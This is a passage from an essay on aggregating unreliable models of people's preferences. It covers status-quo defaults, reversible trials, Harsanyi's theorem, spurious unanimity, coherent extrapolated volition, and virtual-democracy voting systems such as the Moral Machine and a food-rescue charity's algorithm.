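A rule that always applied this penalty would also block desirable changes. Armstrong therefore lets other preferences override it, especially preferences about how a person's values should develop. His example is sexuality, where old assumptions no longer hold and people may be happy with the result after reflection. If the woman had long wanted to become more easily contented, that would count against applying the penalty.

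Armstrong admits that his default is biased towards the status quo, and defends this as prudent. A commenter tested it by reversing the question, asking whether people who already lived in a happy world where nobody could conceive of liberty should change to a world like ours. Someone who opposes the change in both directions may just prefer whichever world she starts in. Armstrong replied that he wants to work out the values a particular person has now, so he treats those values as special.

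This is a good reply when the drug would change the woman's present values, but a weaker one when her present situation is terrible. If she were in constant pain and the only effective treatment would also alter her personality, the default would penalise the treatment for being strange but would not penalise the pain, since she is used to it.

Another commenter argued that the rule follows from ordinary reasoning about errors. A helper who greatly overrates a situation will bring it about, while one who underrates it only misses an opportunity. A helper who kept track of all the probabilities would already allow for this and wouldn't need a separate rule. Four years later, Armstrong said he believed he agreed. But a missed opportunity can be a serious loss, as it would be with his own example of a world without absolute poverty.

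### Asking, waiting and trying things out

Often the helper can reduce the disagreement before he commits to anything. Suppose a woman's present job is worth 7 points a month to her. Half the models of her score a new job at 9 a month and half score it at 1. A month in the new job would show which half is right. Here is what each plan is worth over a year:

| Plan | If the new job is worth 9 | If it is worth 1 | Average |
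|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the present job | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Take the new job for the whole year | 108 | 12 | 60 |
| Try it for a month, then choose | 108 | 78 | 93 |

She should try the new job if she can return to her old one, and otherwise stay. The models disagree by the same amount in both cases, and the answer depends only on whether she can go back. Maximin is a poor rule here because it would have her stay even when she could return, since the worst result of a trial is 78 and the worst result of staying is 84. Someone who always followed it would refuse a chance to learn even when little could be lost.

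A trial works only if the person can still judge the result afterwards. A month of taking heroin is technically reversible, since she can stop buying it, but by then she may want to continue for reasons she would now reject. The same is true of a drug that changes what she enjoys. For this purpose, a choice is reversible only if it preserves both her options and her ability to choose between them.

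A trial also can't settle every kind of disagreement. It can show how much she enjoys the new job, but not how much enjoyment should count compared with achievement.

Asking the person is usually easier, and a helper who can ask generally should. Her answer may depend on the wording or the time of day, so he may have to ask more than once. If her answers still conflict, he has a reason to prefer an action he can undo. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggests a similar policy for AI systems, which is to preserve their ability to satisfy every utility function that might be the right one while they gather evidence about which is.

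However, waiting is not always the cautious choice. If doctors delay giving antibiotics to a patient with pneumonia until his relatives agree, he may die before they reach a decision. A helper has to consider what both waiting and acting would make impossible.

### What would an idealised version of her want?

If the person can't answer, or answers badly, the helper could use idealised reflection and try to work out what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of her would advise. On ideal-advisor views, this advice should reflect what the idealised version would want for the actual person, not for herself. For example, an idealised version who had trained her palate for years might love a subtle, expensive wine, but she would not recommend it to the actual person if that person couldn't taste the difference.

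This works well when the models disagree about facts. An idealised version of the woman would know how the unfamiliar meal tastes to her, so she could say whether the tenth model was right.

But nobody can consult the cellist's idealised self. The helper has to predict her advice with a model, and ten models of the cellist may produce ten idealised versions who give different advice. Even one model may give different results, depending on how the helper idealises her. For example, the idealised cellist may recommend the bliss drug if she first reads philosophers who defend pleasure, but reject it if she first reads those who defend achievement.

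Steiner discusses a related proposal in *Goodhart*, where an AI system imitates human reasoning but thinks faster, longer and better. He expects it to do fairly well at avoiding extremes. But he points out that someone has to decide what counts as better reasoning, and that depends on people's meta-preferences. He also worries that if developers push the improvements too far, the result may no longer reflect the values in the human reasoning they started from.

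A helper can partly check for this by idealising the woman in several reasonable ways. If all the versions give the same advice, he has good reason to follow it. If they disagree, he again has to decide how to combine several models of one person.

### When every option is unfamiliar

Steiner says he wouldn't trust his own judgment of a bizarre situation, especially one that someone had chosen because he would judge it bizarrely. He would want a trusted AI system to examine such situations and avoid them. A commenter replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want AI systems to invent new technologies. Steiner also accepts that avoiding large changes can be a serious loss for people who want large improvements.

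The same problem can arise in one person's life. Suppose a man is unconscious after an accident, and surgeons must choose between two operations today. One will probably leave him paralysed but clear-minded, and the other will probably let him walk but destroy most of his memory. He will die without surgery. Nothing in his past resembles either outcome, so a quantilizer has no trusted set to draw from. If both operations get the same penalty for unfamiliarity, the penalty doesn't change which one ranks higher.

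The surgeons can still look for points on which the models agree. Every reasonable model might give great weight to his ability to recognise his children, which favours the first operation. That operation would also leave him able to judge his new life and refuse further treatment, so he could correct part of the surgeons' mistake if they had chosen wrongly. After the second operation, there might be nobody who could tell whether they had made a mistake.

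This is a strong reason for the first operation, but it isn't decisive. If he had always dreaded paralysis more than anything else, the surgeons would preserve his ability to choose by leaving him paralyzed.

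## How should unreliable preference estimates enter a collective decision?

The surgeons had to estimate what one man would want, but an official who decides for a whole town has to estimate many people's preferences and then aggregate them into a single ranking for the group. The best-known result about how to do this is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It requires a complete utility function for each person, which a model often can't supply in extreme situations.

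### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi assumes that each person ranks lotteries in accordance with expected utility theory and can therefore compare every pair of options. The group's ranking has to meet the same standard, and everyone has to agree on the probabilities. Finally, if every person considers one option at least as good as another, the group's ranking must agree. Economists call this last requirement the Pareto principle. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state what follows from these assumptions. The group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones,

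U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

where no weight is negative and the constant c makes no difference to the ranking.

A case with two people shows why the utilities have to be added. Suppose one plan gives the first person a utility of 10 and the second 0, and another plan does the reverse. A coin toss between the two plans gives each person an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and a third plan that gives each of them 5 for certain. The group must therefore be indifferent too. But the group also follows expected utility theory, so it must value the toss, and therefore the third plan, at the average of its values for the first two plans. Applying the same reasoning to other lotteries shows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

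An official who cares about equality might object to this step and prefer giving each person 5 for certain to a toss that is sure to leave somebody with nothing. The theorem rules out that preference because neither of the two people shares it.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recounts Harsanyi's separate argument that they should be equal, because an impartial chooser would imagine having the same chance of being each person. But as with the cellist's three theories, equal weights mean little until all the utilities are on a common scale.

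Suppose three islanders' preferences can be compared on a common scale, and they must choose between two plans. The ordinary plan is to repair their harbour. The extreme plan is to move all three to a distant country that none of them has seen. Ruth and Tom have friends who emigrated, so a model can predict fairly well how much they would like living there, but Maya's score for moving is an extrapolation.

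| Plan | Ruth | Tom | Maya | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the harbour | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Move abroad | 4 | 4 | 40 (possible range −20 to 40) | 48 (possible range −12 to 48) |

The point estimates favour moving by 48 to 18. But moving is better only if Maya's true score is above 10, and her estimated score of 40 is the highest in its range. If every score in the range were equally likely, her expected score would be 10 and the two plans would tie.

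As with panels of AI judges, larger groups reduce this problem only if the errors differ from person to person. Even then, one enormous score can outweigh all the others. For example, an estimated gain of 3 million points for one person outweighs a loss of 2 points for each of a million others.

### Treating unreliable comparisons as incomplete

An official could instead decline to rank the two plans for Maya. Danan and colleagues extend Harsanyi's theorem to people with incomplete preferences. They say someone's preferences might be incomplete in practice because she is unable to rank the options, or because the evidence only partly reveals her complete ranking. Either could be true of Maya.

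In the extended theorem, each person has a set of utility functions instead of one. A person ranks one option at least as high as another only if every function in her set scores it at least as high. Maya's set includes functions that score moving at −20, at 40, and at values in between, so she ranks neither plan above the other. If the group respects unanimity and a technical condition holds, the group also has a set of utility functions, each a weighted sum of one function from each person's set.

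With equal weights, the totals for moving run from −12 to 48. A group that keeps all these totals will leave the two plans unranked, because some are above 18 and others below it. But the theorem also allows the group to be more decisive than its members. It could keep only the total that uses Maya's score of −20, so that repairing the harbour wins, or only the total that uses 40, so that moving wins. Both choices respect unanimity, so the official still has to decide how cautious to be about Maya.

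Bernheim and Rangel propose a criterion for groups that avoids adding altogether. An option x is a weak generalised Pareto optimum if

no available option y exists that every person unambiguously chooses over x,

where unambiguous choice has the meaning they gave it for one person. They prove that at least one such optimum always exists. On the island, both plans qualify. Moving qualifies because the evidence doesn't show that Maya would always choose the harbour over it, and it would still qualify if a million more people like Ruth and Tom opposed it. The usual Pareto criterion also permits a plan that one person wants and a million oppose. Bernheim and Rangel's version permits one that a million oppose and nobody clearly wants.

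How often a rule like this fails to decide depends on how consistent people are. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bouacida and Martin, 2020) tested the unambiguous-choice relation on individuals, using ten years of grocery records from 1,193 people living alone and an experiment in which 102 students chose between payment plans. All the shoppers and about half the students made inconsistent choices. Even so, the relation usually gave clear guidance about what these inconsistent people should have. On average, it left about 1.3 options in each set they chose from, where 1 would be a complete answer.

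That result is encouraging for grocery purchases, but an earlier version of *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* found that the relation gave no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of demand. The relation worked because people's actual choices were consistent enough, and there is less reason to expect such consistency in situations people have never faced.

It is harder to show clearly that everyone in a group prefers a plan than to show it for one person. Suppose every member prefers the same plan, and for each member there is an independent 90% chance that the evidence shows this clearly. The evidence will be clear for every member about 35% of the time in a group of ten, and about 0.5% of the time in a group of 50. A rule that requires clear evidence for every member would therefore almost never approve the plan in the group of 50, even though everyone prefers it.

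Adding up ranges can also be too cautious. Suppose 100 people would each gain an estimated 2 points from a new clinic, but each person's true result could be anywhere from −3 to 7. The total could then be anywhere from −300 to 700, so a rule that considers every combination can't rank the clinic above or below having no clinic. But if the errors are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, the total has a standard deviation of only about 29 points around its expected value of 200, so the clinic is almost certain to do good overall. The wide range is appropriate only if the errors could all be in the same direction, for instance because one flawed model produced every estimate.

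### When people agree for incompatible reasons

Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that unanimity sometimes carries no weight, even though it seems to be the safest evidence a group could offer. Both Harsanyi's theorem and its extension depend on unanimity. Mongin imagines a poor country, with old crafts and a peaceful way of life, that could build a bridge to a rich and rapidly modernising neighbour. Some citizens support the bridge because they expect foreign goods and people to sweep away a society they consider backward. The rest support it because they expect little extra traffic, which would make life slightly easier and leave intact the traditions they value. Everyone wants the bridge, but one of the two groups must be wrong about its effects.

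Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He argues that an official needs a reason to rank the bridge above no bridge, and that people's preferences are not themselves a reason. The official must look to the reasons behind those preferences, which here contradict each other. The people's agreement therefore doesn't support building the bridge, but it doesn't count against building it either.

A duel makes the arithmetic clearer. In Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, two gentlemen each assign a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling the duel off and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If p is a man's estimate of his own chance of winning, he wants to fight when

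p − 5(1 − p) > 0,

which means when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. Both men put it at 85% or more, so both prefer to fight. But their chances of winning can't add up to 170%. Whoever wins, the two utilities add up to −4, so an official who adds them will prefer no duel whatever she believes about the men's skill.

Cases like this explain why Harsanyi's result fails once people disagree about probabilities. If the group has to respect every unanimous preference, including the gentlemen's, then in general no ranking that follows expected utility theory can take everyone's wishes into account. Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto principle only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If all the members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted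 sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities.

The restricted principle blocks the duel, but it can still lead to bad decisions. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say 90 black and 10 white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Suppose both say odd. Someone who drew black would have said even, since the other person probably drew black too and the total would be zero. So both drew white, and the total is two. Both people put the chance of an even total at 10%, but an observer who knows how the experiment works can be certain that they are wrong. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the restricted principle can oblige a group to follow a preference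 that all its members would drop if they pooled what they knew.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, instead count a unanimous preference only if some single set of beliefs would lead everyone to have it. The duel fails this test because no estimate gives both men a chance above 83%. Ordinary trade passes because two farmers with different tastes can hold the same beliefs and still both want to swap apples for pears.

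Spurious unanimity is a particular danger when models predict people's preferences. Suppose models predict that Ruth and Tom would both like to move abroad. If the official sees only the scores, she will count two votes in favour. But Ruth may want to go because she expects the islanders to stay together in the new country, and Tom because he expects them to scatter. Experience tends to correct such expectations in familiar situations, but nobody on the island has experience of moving, so the official needs to know what Ruth and Tom expect as well as their scores.

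Shared hesitation can mislead in the same way. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians, Ann and Bob, consider a reform. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one outcome, and the reverse in the other. Keeping the present policy gives both of them 0. Each thinks the chance of the first outcome is somewhere between 20% and 80%. At 80%, Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform, and at 20% she expects to lose 50, so she can't say that the present policy is at least as good. Bob can't say so either, because he expects to gain 10 at 20% and lose 50 at 80%.

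The reform loses 40 points in total whichever way the world turns out, which is a reason for the group to reject it even though both politicians withhold judgment. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group which always respects shared hesitation must, in most cases, take only one person's tastes into account. They propose respecting it only where people's tastes agree. Suppose the reform instead gave both politicians 30 in the first case and −70 in the second, so that it needed a 70% chance of the first case to break even. If Ann puts that chance between 60% and 80%, and Bob between 20% and 30%, neither is willing to call the reform at least as good as the present policy. Under the proposed rule, the group could not approve it by adopting Ann's highest estimate of 80%.

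### Whether to combine models or people first

Ann and Bob were each unsure, yet the total for the two of them was certain. An official has to combine estimates across models, because she is unsure how to describe each person, and across people, because the decision affects several of them. The order in which she does this can therefore change her decision.

Suppose the country where the islanders might go has two empty houses, one on a busy square and one in a forest. One plan gives Ruth the house on the square and Tom the house in the forest. The official has two models of what emigrants need. In the first they need company, and in the second they need quiet. Another plan gives Ruth and Tom a plain flat each, worth 3 to its occupant under either model.

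| Plan and model | Ruth | Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, if emigrants need company | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Houses, if emigrants need quiet | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Flats, on either model | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A cautious official might take each person's lowest score across the models and then add these scores. The houses then get 0 and the flats get 6, so she chooses the flats. An equally cautious official might add the scores within each model and then take the lowest total. The houses then get 10, and she chooses them. If both officials used averages instead of lowest scores, the order would make no difference. Ruth's and Tom's average scores for the houses are 5 each, which add up to 10, and the average of the two totals is also 10.

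The first official protects Ruth and Tom against both being miserable in their houses. If one of the two models is right about all emigrants, that outcome can't happen, and she has given up 4 points for nothing. But if Ruth might need quiet while Tom needs company, the official has to consider four combinations. In one of them the houses are worth nothing to either person, so the lowest total is 0 in either order. The choice of order therefore depends on whether a mistake about one person would also be a mistake about the other.

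Fairness is another reason to choose the flats. On either model, the houses leave somebody with 0. An official who thinks it wrong to sacrifice one person's welfare to raise the total could prefer 3 each even if she knew which model was right, and better evidence about emigrants would not change her mind. Taking each person's minimum first can make this judgment about fairness look like caution about the models, so the two reasons are worth keeping apart.

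### Should a badly modelled person count for less?

The official might give Maya a smaller weight because her score is unreliable. If she counts for a tenth as much as the others, the harbour gets 6 + 6 + 0.6 = 12.6 and moving gets 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The harbour wins, which seems sensible given how little anyone knows about how she would find life abroad.

The same weight can produce unfair results in other decisions. Suppose another plan is worth 7 each to Ruth and Tom and 0 to Maya, and that all three scores are reliable. With equal weights, it loses to the harbour by 14 to 18. With Maya's weight at a tenth, it wins by 14 to 12.6. Maya then loses 6 points so that Ruth and Tom can gain 1 each, because a model was once unreliable at predicting her view of a different plan.

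In practice, the people who would lose influence are likely to be those missing from the data or unable to speak for themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly warns about averaging people's judgments of harm. If most people who label training data don't notice some kinds of discrimination, an AI system that learns from the majority will cause harm. The paper suggests giving more weight to those a harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it. A passenger with a rare disability may be the hardest to predict but know best whether a new station is usable.

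A better way to allow for unreliable evidence is to correct the estimate and leave the person's weight alone. Suppose scores on the island usually vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 3, and the model's errors about life abroad have a standard deviation of 20. The correction that reduced the estimate for the unfamiliar meal gives

5 + (40 − 5) × 3² ÷ (3² + 20²) ≈ 5.8.

Moving then totals 13.8, and the harbour wins without any change in Maya's standing. Her reliable scores for other plans keep their full effect. But the correction pulls the estimate of her preference towards the islanders' average, so if she really has unusual needs, the official will underestimate them.

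Gilboa and colleagues' theorem helps here because it weights people's beliefs separately from their utilities. An engineer's forecast of storm damage to the harbour can then count for more than Tom's, while their wishes count equally. Knowledge seems a good reason for extra influence over a group's forecasts, but a much weaker one for extra influence over its goals.

### Limiting how much one score can do

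Another option is to cap every score. With a cap of 9, moving gets 4 + 4 + 9 = 17 and loses to the harbour. With a cap of 10 the plans tie, and with a cap of 11 moving wins. The official has to choose the cap without knowing how strongly people could feel about an outcome nobody has experienced.

Relative utilitarianism, which *Bayesian social aggregation* mentions, sets the limits in a more principled way. It rescales each person's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds them. With only the two plans available, the harbour scores 1 for Ruth, 1 for Tom and 0 for Maya, while moving scores 0, 0 and 1. The harbour wins 2 to 1, whether Maya's extrapolated score is 40 or 40,000.

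This protects the group against an exaggerated estimate, but it also discounts a real catastrophe. If moving would ruin Maya's life and the others liked it slightly better than staying, she would lose by the same 2 to 1. The result can also depend on which other options are included. Suppose someone adds a plan to abandon the island without any help, which scores −94 for Ruth, −94 for Tom and 6 for Maya. On the new scale, moving gets 0.98 from both Ruth and Tom, because it is much closer to their best option than to their new worst one. Its total rises to 0.98 + 0.98 + 1 = 2.96 while the harbour's stays at 2, so adding a plan that nobody would choose reverses the decision.

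One could avoid this by fixing each person's scale in advance, using the best and worst outcomes she could ever face. But models of her preferences are least reliable for those outcomes, so an error about a remote extreme would affect how much weight her preferences got in every ordinary decision.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes the procedure a group uses to make decisions from the standard that determines whether those decisions are right. A limit on scores can be a good procedure for officials with poor evidence even if people's welfare has no such limit. An official who sees the limit as part of the procedure can lift it when the evidence improves, for example after Maya has spent a summer abroad.

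### Acting only where extrapolated wishes agree

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

The proposal handles some of the difficulties well. If the islanders' better-informed versions all knew what would happen after they moved, their agreement to move couldn't rest on contradictory forecasts, as the citizens' agreement about the bridge did. And if Maya's informed self gave moving a score of 40 while Ruth's and Tom's still gave it 4, there would be no agreement to act on, so the others wouldn't have to leave because of her high score.

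The decision then depends on the extrapolation, where models of people are weakest. If an official idealises all three islanders in the same way, her method could itself create the agreement she finds. For example, if she had each of them read the same philosophers, they might all end up wanting to go. Genuine agreement may also be rare. Carlsmith doubted that even classical and negative utilitarians, who start from similar ideas, would converge after long reflection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* groups Yudkowsky's proposal with older ideal-observer theories and says it is far from clear how to put such principles into practice.

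Waiting for agreement also favours the status quo. That is reasonable while the harbour works and the islanders can revisit the question next year. But if the sea is rising and the last ship leaves in a month, doing nothing is an extreme plan too, because it could leave them stranded.

### Asking people and negotiating norms

The official could also give the question back to the islanders. Maya may not know what life abroad would be worth to her, but she can say whether she is willing to find out, and she can ask for a visit first. Discussion exposes spurious unanimity. If the two groups who support the bridge explained their reasons to each other, they would discover that they expect different amounts of traffic. They could then ask for a traffic study before building anything.

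Asking doesn't remove the need to aggregate across people, because the islanders may still disagree. It can also make the scores less accurate. If Maya knows the official will add up the islanders' scores, she has a reason to say 40 even if she believes 12. Some people a decision affects can't answer, including young children and anyone not yet born.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, partly on practical grounds, that AI systems should not try to maximise humanity's aggregate preferences. A single system that inferred everybody's preferences and planned the whole economy around them would face an intractable calculation, whereas they note that markets can sometimes coordinate people with exponentially less computation. They also consider the project politically unrealistic, because every developer capable of building such a system has investors and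 a government to satisfy, so the system would probably serve its creators. Even without these obstacles, someone would have to decide how to compare one person's gains with another's, and they doubt that people will ever agree on a single scale.

One proposal is to have people negotiate norms for different AI systems according to what each system is for. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. Such norms are easier to agree on than a ranking of every possible outcome, because people with very different values can accept the same rule, such as a speed limit.

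On the island, a norm could make Maya's score unnecessary. The three could agree that the community will pay for the passage of anyone who wants to emigrate, that nobody has to go, and that those who stay will get a repaired harbour. Maya can then stay if the model was wrong about her, or leave without making Ruth and Tom go too if it was right. Where a decision can be divided like this, it is hard to see why the official should add up scores first.

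Some decisions can't be divided. The islanders might have money for only one of the two plans, or the move might work only if everyone goes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people may fail to agree. When an AI system has little effect on outsiders, they think each party can use its own system. When it could do serious damage to others, they see a real danger of conflict or exploitation, and hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards to avoid the worst outcomes.

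One suggestion for agreements that nobody has made is to follow norms that people would accept. This again requires predicting people. To work out which terms Maya would accept in a situation she has never faced, a negotiator needs a model of her, and that model may be no better than the one that produced the score of 40. A representative who bargains on behalf of a child has the same problem.

Bargaining also tends to favour people who would lose little by walking away. If Tom owns the only boat, he may get most of what he wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two tests of whether an agreement is fair. The first is whether everyone benefits compared with a fair starting position, and the second is whether people can justify the terms to each other on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. They lean towards the second, though they don't examine the question in full. Applying either test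 would require someone to judge how much Maya stands to lose.

Situations can also arise that nobody considered when negotiating the norms. A rule that nobody has to leave the island works while the island is habitable. But if a storm destroys its only source of fresh water, Ruth and Tom may have to choose between breaking the rule and staying behind with Maya, and their agreement may not help them decide.

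## What happens when learned models of people vote for them?

Ruth and Tom had time to argue about a case their agreement didn't cover. A self-driving car whose brakes fail has perhaps a second to choose what to hit, which is too little time to hold a vote. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed letting models of people vote instead, an approach that researchers later named virtual democracy.

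### From sample cases to a vote

Suppose a charity has a truckload of food to give to a pantry, a shelter or a school. It has already asked each of its voters to compare pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in features such as distance and the time since their last delivery. From one voter's answers, it fits a model that gives each feature a weight. An option's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and in the version that Noothigattu and colleagues used,

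P(A preferred to B) = Φ(score of A − score of B).

The function Φ comes from the bell curve. It gives 50% for a difference of 0, 84% for a difference of 1 and 98% for a difference of 2.

Suppose that, for one voter, the model subtracts 0.1 from a recipient's score for each kilometre of distance and adds 0.3 for each week since its last delivery. The pantry is 10 km away and last got food four weeks ago, so it scores −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. The shelter is 2 km away and last got food one week ago, so it scores 0.1. The school is 5 km away and got food yesterday, so it scores about −0.5. The model therefore predicts that she would rank the pantry first, the shelter second and the school third, but it gives only a 54% chance that she prefers the pantry to the shelter. The charity predicts every other voter's ranking in the same way and combines the rankings with a voting rule.

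### The Moral Machine

The first large system used answers from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors 13 dilemmas per session. In each one, a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups, and the visitor chooses which. The groups differ in size, age, sex, fitness and species, in whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and in whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people and fitted a model with 23 weights to each person.

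That is about 14 answers per person, too few to determine 23 weights. In simulations with 20 voters, ten features and five options, the learned models picked the same winner as the voters' true preferences 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% after 100. The Moral Machine models had fewer than half as many answers per person as the 30-comparison simulations, and more than twice as many features. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that later work predicted answers better by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. This fills the gaps in one person's model with other people's answers, as the population-based predictors for patients do.

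A car can't run 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the researchers averaged the models' weights into a single summary model. They proved that almost any reasonable voting rule, applied to the preferences this model implies, would accept the highest-scoring option. The choice of voting rule hardly matters, but only because the averaging has already combined the voters' preferences.

Averaging people's weights can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose two people favour hitting a wall by 1 point each, and a third favours swerving by 3. A majority would vote to hit the wall, but the average favours swerving by (3 − 1 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. The third person outweighs the other two, as Maya's score of 40 outweighed her neighbours'. In this model, a difference of 3 means she would choose swerving about 99.9% of the time, so she gets extra influence for choosing so consistently,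 whether or not she has more at stake.

Such reversals seem to have been rare. The summary model agreed with a vote of the individual models in 98.2% of test cases with two options, and in 95.1% of those with ten. These figures measure agreement between models, not accuracy about people, and nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen in the test cases.

Later researchers avoided the shortage of answers by modelling whole countries. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) fitted one model to each country's Moral Machine answers, let the countries vote, and compared the results with those of a single model trained on all the answers. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also treats each country as a voter, with 24 weights, and has it approve the top 20%, 30% or 40% of the options. But if a country's people are split 53 to 47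 on a question, its model may still cast the country's whole vote for one side.

### How one wrong prediction can change the winner

When individual models vote separately, the choice of rule matters again. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, asked which rules would usually give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true ones. Here is a small version of the kind of case they analyse, with eleven voters at the charity:

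| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Pantry | Shelter | School |
| 5 | Shelter | School | Pantry |

One family of rules follows the majority in each pair. The pantry beats both the shelter and the school by 6 to 5, so it wins under these rules. The Borda count instead gives each option points for its position in each ranking, here 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. The shelter wins with 16 points, while the pantry gets 12 and the school 5.

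Now suppose the model of one of the six voters swaps the pantry and the shelter. The predictions are still right about 32 of the 33 pairs. But the shelter now beats the pantry by 6 to 5, so the winner under majority comparisons changes. Under the Borda count the shelter leads by 17 to 11 and wins as before.

More voters would not solve this. Suppose 540 people rank the pantry just above the shelter, and 460 rank the shelter first and the pantry last. If the models get 10% of the close comparisons wrong and none of the others, the pantry's predicted support falls from 540 to about 486, and it loses. The errors don't cancel because they all occur among the pantry's supporters. Kahng and colleagues prove that for every rule in the majority family, there are electorates with wide margins where, given enough voters, prediction errors will almost certainly reverse the order of two options.

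For the Borda count they prove nearly the opposite. If two options' average scores are far enough apart, the chance that errors reverse them falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. Their model of error makes a predicted ranking less likely the more pairs it gets wrong:

P(predicted ranking) ∝ φᵈ,

where d is the number of pairs on which it differs from the person's true ranking, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for worse predictors. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the Borda count made no mistakes when φ was 0.3 or less and the voters had broadly similar preferences. At higher values it made some, mostly between options with similar scores.

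Voting by learned models can fail when scores are close. Suppose three people rank the pantry first, the shelter second, the school third and a clinic last, while two others agree except that they put the shelter above the pantry. If the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the pantry beats the shelter 13 to 12. If a model wrongly puts the pantry last for one of those two people, the pantry loses 12 to 11, although a majority still prefers it to the shelter.

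A voting rule that tolerates the models' errors can still be the wrong rule to use. In the table, the two rules disagreed before any model made a mistake, and six of the eleven voters preferred the pantry to the shelter. If the charity thinks the majority should prevail, the Borda count will reliably give it the wrong winner.

### A charity that tried it

Kahng and colleagues were working with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that sends volunteers to carry donated food to organisations that need it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the charity's donors, recipients, volunteers and employees helped design an algorithm to choose where each donation goes. Each participant built a model of their own views, and the models voted by the Borda count.

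The system had only a few dozen voters, but each answered roughly 100 comparisons. The models predicted about 90% of pairwise choices correctly. The participants also decided how much weight each group's votes should have. The system recommended recipients to the charity's staff. Staff could click on a recipient to see its average position in each group's predicted rankings and the features that made it stand out.

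Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and they trusted the resulting algorithm and considered it fair. The algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had when it was tested on past donations, without losing efficiency. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the managers made decisions.

This is the best evidence here that people may accept being represented by a model. People's confidence in their models is weaker evidence that the models were accurate, since people in another experiment often failed to recognise which way of instructing an AI model served them better. Lee and colleagues also found that how a model is built may influence the beliefs it records. The decisions were also routine, since the charity makes them constantly, the voters know the work, and a pantry that loses one donation can get the next.

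### People who answer the same question differently

A 90% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people give the same answer when they see the same case again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this with a choice that hospitals face: which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 imaginary cases in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

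When nearly everyone agreed about a case, individuals hardly ever changed their answer. In the second study's three controversial cases, people departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time in all six cases. People took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds in one case compared with 9.1 for their usual answers, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People were also less consistent when a model fitted to their other choices gave the two patients similar scores.

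These lapses limit what any model can achieve. If someone chooses Patient A 86% of the time and nothing observable distinguishes the other occasions, a perfect model of her will be right 86% of the time. Her own answer from last week would do worse. Two of her answers would match only when both were usual or both unusual, which happens

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76%

of the time, if the answers are independent.

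Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% to 83% of all possible cases. Much of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to so few answers, rather than from people changing their principles every few days. When the researchers simulated a person who always followed one fixed rule, models of different sessions still agreed only about 89% of the time.

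*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much of the same group, found a similar pattern among 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. They changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. One kind of individual model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models both shifted most than for the steadiest people. Models of the least steady group also tended to get worse in later sessions, only days after training.

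Some participants relied more and more on the one feature that mattered most to them, which makes it hard to decide which of their answers a model should learn. The later answers are better evidence of their values if they were working out what they thought, but the earlier ones are better if they were tired of reading about kidney patients. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the smoker's problem arises here too, even though all the participants were trying to answer honestly.

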